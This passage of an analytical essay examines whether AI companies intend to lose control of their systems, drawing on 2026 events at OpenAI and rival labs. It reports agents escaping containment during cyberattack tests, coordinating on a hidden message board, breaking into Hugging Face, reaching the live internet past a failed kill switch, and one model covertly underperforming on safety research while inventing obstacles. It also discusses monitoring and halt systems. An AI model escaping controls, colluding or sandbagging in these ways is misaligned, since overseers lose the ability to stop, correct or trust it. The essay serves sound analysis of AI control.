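Different explanations can apply to the same company, depending on the kind of control. A company may knowingly accept that nobody can explain its model and still not expect the model to break out of a test.

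### Machines that work alone

Dupuy's best evidence would be what the companies are trying to build. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, such as by running programs or searching the web, and much of its value is that nobody has to watch it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, says the company had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI's staff also use new models that can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

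The programmer of a genetic algorithm still makes this bargain. They leave the individual steps to the program but want it to produce the result they asked for, just as someone who hires a plumber wants the tap to work without having to direct every turn of the wrench.

AI that helps build its own successors comes closer to what Dupuy described. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI has chosen to pursue it. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a September essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected the systems of the next few years "to increasingly drive their own development". Pachocki thought OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it. The company gave this lower priority because it considered two other goals more urgent: recursive self-improvement and automating research on alignment, the work of making AI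 systems behave as people intend.

OpenAI is therefore deliberately starting a process whose course it cannot foresee, but half of its stated reason is to gain control. It hopes that models will work out how to keep more capable models under control. It would give up some control over the research to get more control over the product. The plan may well fail, but that doesn't mean OpenAI intends it to. In the same essay, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

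Two months later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote, much as Amodei had, that developers are mostly "harnessing" a model's intelligence rather than designing it. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used these figures to calculate for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. An improvement of that size would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one year at the new rate.

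Engineers used to be able to forecast loss better than anything else, so the change of pace has left them less able to predict. Pachocki thought that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining might follow as soon as 2027. Like Dupuy's engineers, he plainly hopes for discoveries that nobody can list beforehand. But he published the figures to make the technology easier to control. He wanted rival companies to agree on a common measure of progress and tie safety requirements to it, and he gave up a commercial advantage by showing them where OpenAI stood.

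Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about how much AI contributes to its own research. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Neither statement suggests that the lab is reluctant to use AI this way. Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless warned that recursive self-improvement might need limits.

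### The quarrel over handing over decisions

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public about whether people should let superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) make decisions for society. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. She cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. She also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

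Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks. But those remarks don't clearly contradict his denial, because a society can let a machine do a dangerous job without letting it govern, just as an airline that uses an autopilot can stop using it.

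A permanent handover would be different, since it would mean deliberately giving up the power to stop the system. Anyone who wants that fits Dupuy's words about losing command "by design" better than the engineers he had in mind, but the motive is different. People who defend handing over decisions point to self-driving cars and say that people should step back once the machine is demonstrably safer. They want a system they can rely on, and surprise would be a reason to take the decision back. The old slide also puts its god in a box, so whoever wrote it seems to have wanted the machine to rule and people to contain it. One slide is weak evidence of what a company wants now.

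Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this expectation the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He thought nobody could stop superintelligence at this point and saw no alternative.

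Dupuy's theory of forecasts fits this situation better than his theory of what engineers want. Expecting to lose control is different from aiming to, but his work with Grinbaum on forecasts explains why the expectation might matter as much. If the people who could prevent a handover all believe that it will happen, they may stop trying to prevent it, and the forecast will come true, like the traffic forecast of 667 cars. Ball's lecture was an attempt to break this circle.

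On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the opposite aim in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called human control both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how far superintelligence should exceed people. Such statements are easy to make, and OpenAI had something to gain from the contrast with a rival. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused other AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The companies' actions when they actually lost control are better evidence of their aims.

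### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

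METR investigated and published its findings in August. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and hundreds of agents took part in the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, so it wanted them to show a dangerous ability. It did not want them to use that ability on another company, and it called the incident a "warning shot". The test had a score, like the hiker's algorithm, and was meant to be contained, like Ray's simulated computer. This time the containment failed, and the agents' pursuit of a high score seems to have helped cause the failure.

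Negligence is partly to blame. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every test or training run in which models used tools. The company knew enough about the danger to monitor some of its models, but misjudged where the danger was.

In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers.

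A company could spend this money to protect its reputation, or because nobody will buy agents that attack other businesses. In either case, it wants agents it can control. If OpenAI had been aiming for non-mastery, in the sense of being unable to stop its models, it would have had no reason to pay for the new containment measures.

### The September pause

The new barriers failed within weeks. On 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

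The second assumption held. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false, and were otherwise supposed to pause the work. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. For a while, then, OpenAI had trouble stopping the run, which is the kind of control that matters most in an emergency.

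OpenAI kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation until 1 October. In November it described a new central halt system in *Control Room*. The system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it is supposed to do so even if the control room itself breaks down. It doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program. However, it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

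OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, explains that the company now relies mainly on containment during training because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before its release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that every large reinforcement learning run should require safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

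These measures are strong evidence that OpenAI did not want its models to escape. It is harder to tell from them whether negligence or competition was to blame. Even a careless developer would build a faster stop button after finding that the old one was too slow. But OpenAI had known since July that its agents could get out, and it still resumed training before it had a reliable way to stop them. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The second failure is harder to excuse as a surprise. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

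### A model that did worse work on safety

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. It did worse on those presented as safety research and did not mention this. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference.

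The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with doubts about the ethics of the work. Some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. The company could not find the exact cause.

OpenAI had not specified this behaviour, did not predict it and cannot fully explain it. It could still switch the model off, but that helps only if someone notices a problem, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this one. The finding also threatens the plan Pachocki had used to justify pursuing recursive self-improvement. That plan relies on AI to do alignment research, so it could fail if a model quietly does the research badly.

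Nobody at OpenAI had an evident reason to want this, and the company published the result even though it reflected badly on its product. The episode looks most like an accident, but OpenAI knew it was using a training method whose side effects it could not foresee.

### What competition explains

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its competitors, as the competition explanation predicts.

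The companies have also asked for rules that would bind their rivals. Condon reported in September that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. President Trump answered that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. In November OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards worked before passing agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and notes that the proposal did not settle the threshold or how to pass the check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a call for safeguards before each step up.

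People who wanted to lose control would not ask a government to stop them, but a company can safely ask for a rule it doesn't expect to get, and a proposal without a threshold commits nobody to anything yet. Competition is also a convenient excuse, since every company can blame the others. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone. The Next Web reported that in August, between the Hugging Face break-in and the second pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. So competition did not make a pause impossible, although OpenAI's pauses each lasted only about two weeks or less.

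Mowshowitz thought competition also influenced what the companies built, pushing them towards AI that was better at improving itself. He would have preferred AI that was worse at that and better at mathematics or medicine. Pachocki gave a different reason for the companies' choice, his hope of automating alignment research. Both may be right, because a model that speeds up a company's research also helps it stay ahead of competitors.

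The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria had a tempting project but were not in a serious race to complete it. This gives some support for blaming competition for AI developers' decision to continue, though AI also has customers and immediate uses, which mirror bacteria did not.

### Is a foreseen loss an intended one?

Dupuy's defenders could say that this excuses the developers too easily. The developers chose a method they knew would produce systems they could not fully control, and someone who knowingly chooses a method also chooses its results. For example, a man who blows up an aeroplane in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo can't excuse the passengers' deaths by saying he meant them no harm.

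In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called such results "obliquely" intentional, meaning that the person knows they will follow but isn't aiming for them. English judges use a similar idea in murder cases. Since 1998, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from what he did and he realised this. Someone who merely takes an unjustified risk of killing is reckless, which can still be a serious crime.

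By this standard the defenders are right about explanation, because a developer who starts training a large network can be virtually certain that nobody will be able to explain everything it does. They are wrong about the break-ins. OpenAI knew that its agents might get out and had built barriers to prevent it, so the fair charge is recklessness. The employee whom Teslo met is a harder case, because he believes that superintelligence will end human self-government and still helps build it. He says it will happen with or without him, but if all his colleagues reason the same way, their belief helps make it happen.

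Even oblique intention differs from the aim Dupuy described. In 1987, the American philosopher Michael Bratman compared two bomber pilots. One wants to kill children to terrorise the enemy. The other wants to destroy a weapons factory and knows that children in the school next door will die. If somebody moved the children away, the first pilot would have to change his plan, while the second would bomb the factory anyway. OpenAI behaved like the second pilot, because it kept pursuing capability after each setback. When its agents got out, it strengthened their containment and went back to training capable models.

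This difference matters more for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. Dupuy wanted scientists to reflect on their aims, which might help if they were seeking non-mastery. A developer who already dislikes the danger but fears losing to a competitor needs assurance that the competitor will stop too.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The clearest test would be whether a developer knowingly chose the harder to monitor of two equally capable models. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki believes that this monitoring is becoming less effective, and leaked reports of changes to OpenAI's models had raised fears of a race towards models that are harder to monitor. Competition could explain a developer's move to unreadable reasoning if it improved performance.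 But if the developer gained no performance and knew it was making the model harder to monitor, that would be the evidence Dupuy never found that developers are trying to lose control.

A binding agreement among the leading companies and countries would test whether competition explains why developers accept the danger. Developers who had accepted it only because of their rivals should slow down willingly and support inspections. If they lobbied against the agreement once it had a definite threshold, or looked for ways around it, competition would look like an excuse.

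Investigators would need records from before a failure to tell whether it came from negligence or competition. For example, after the July break-in, somebody at OpenAI decided that training could resume. The messages behind that decision would show whether anyone had warned that the agents might get out again, and what answer they received. It was negligence if nobody had thought of the risk, but if managers knew of it and replied that a rival was about to release a better model, they had accepted it in order to compete.
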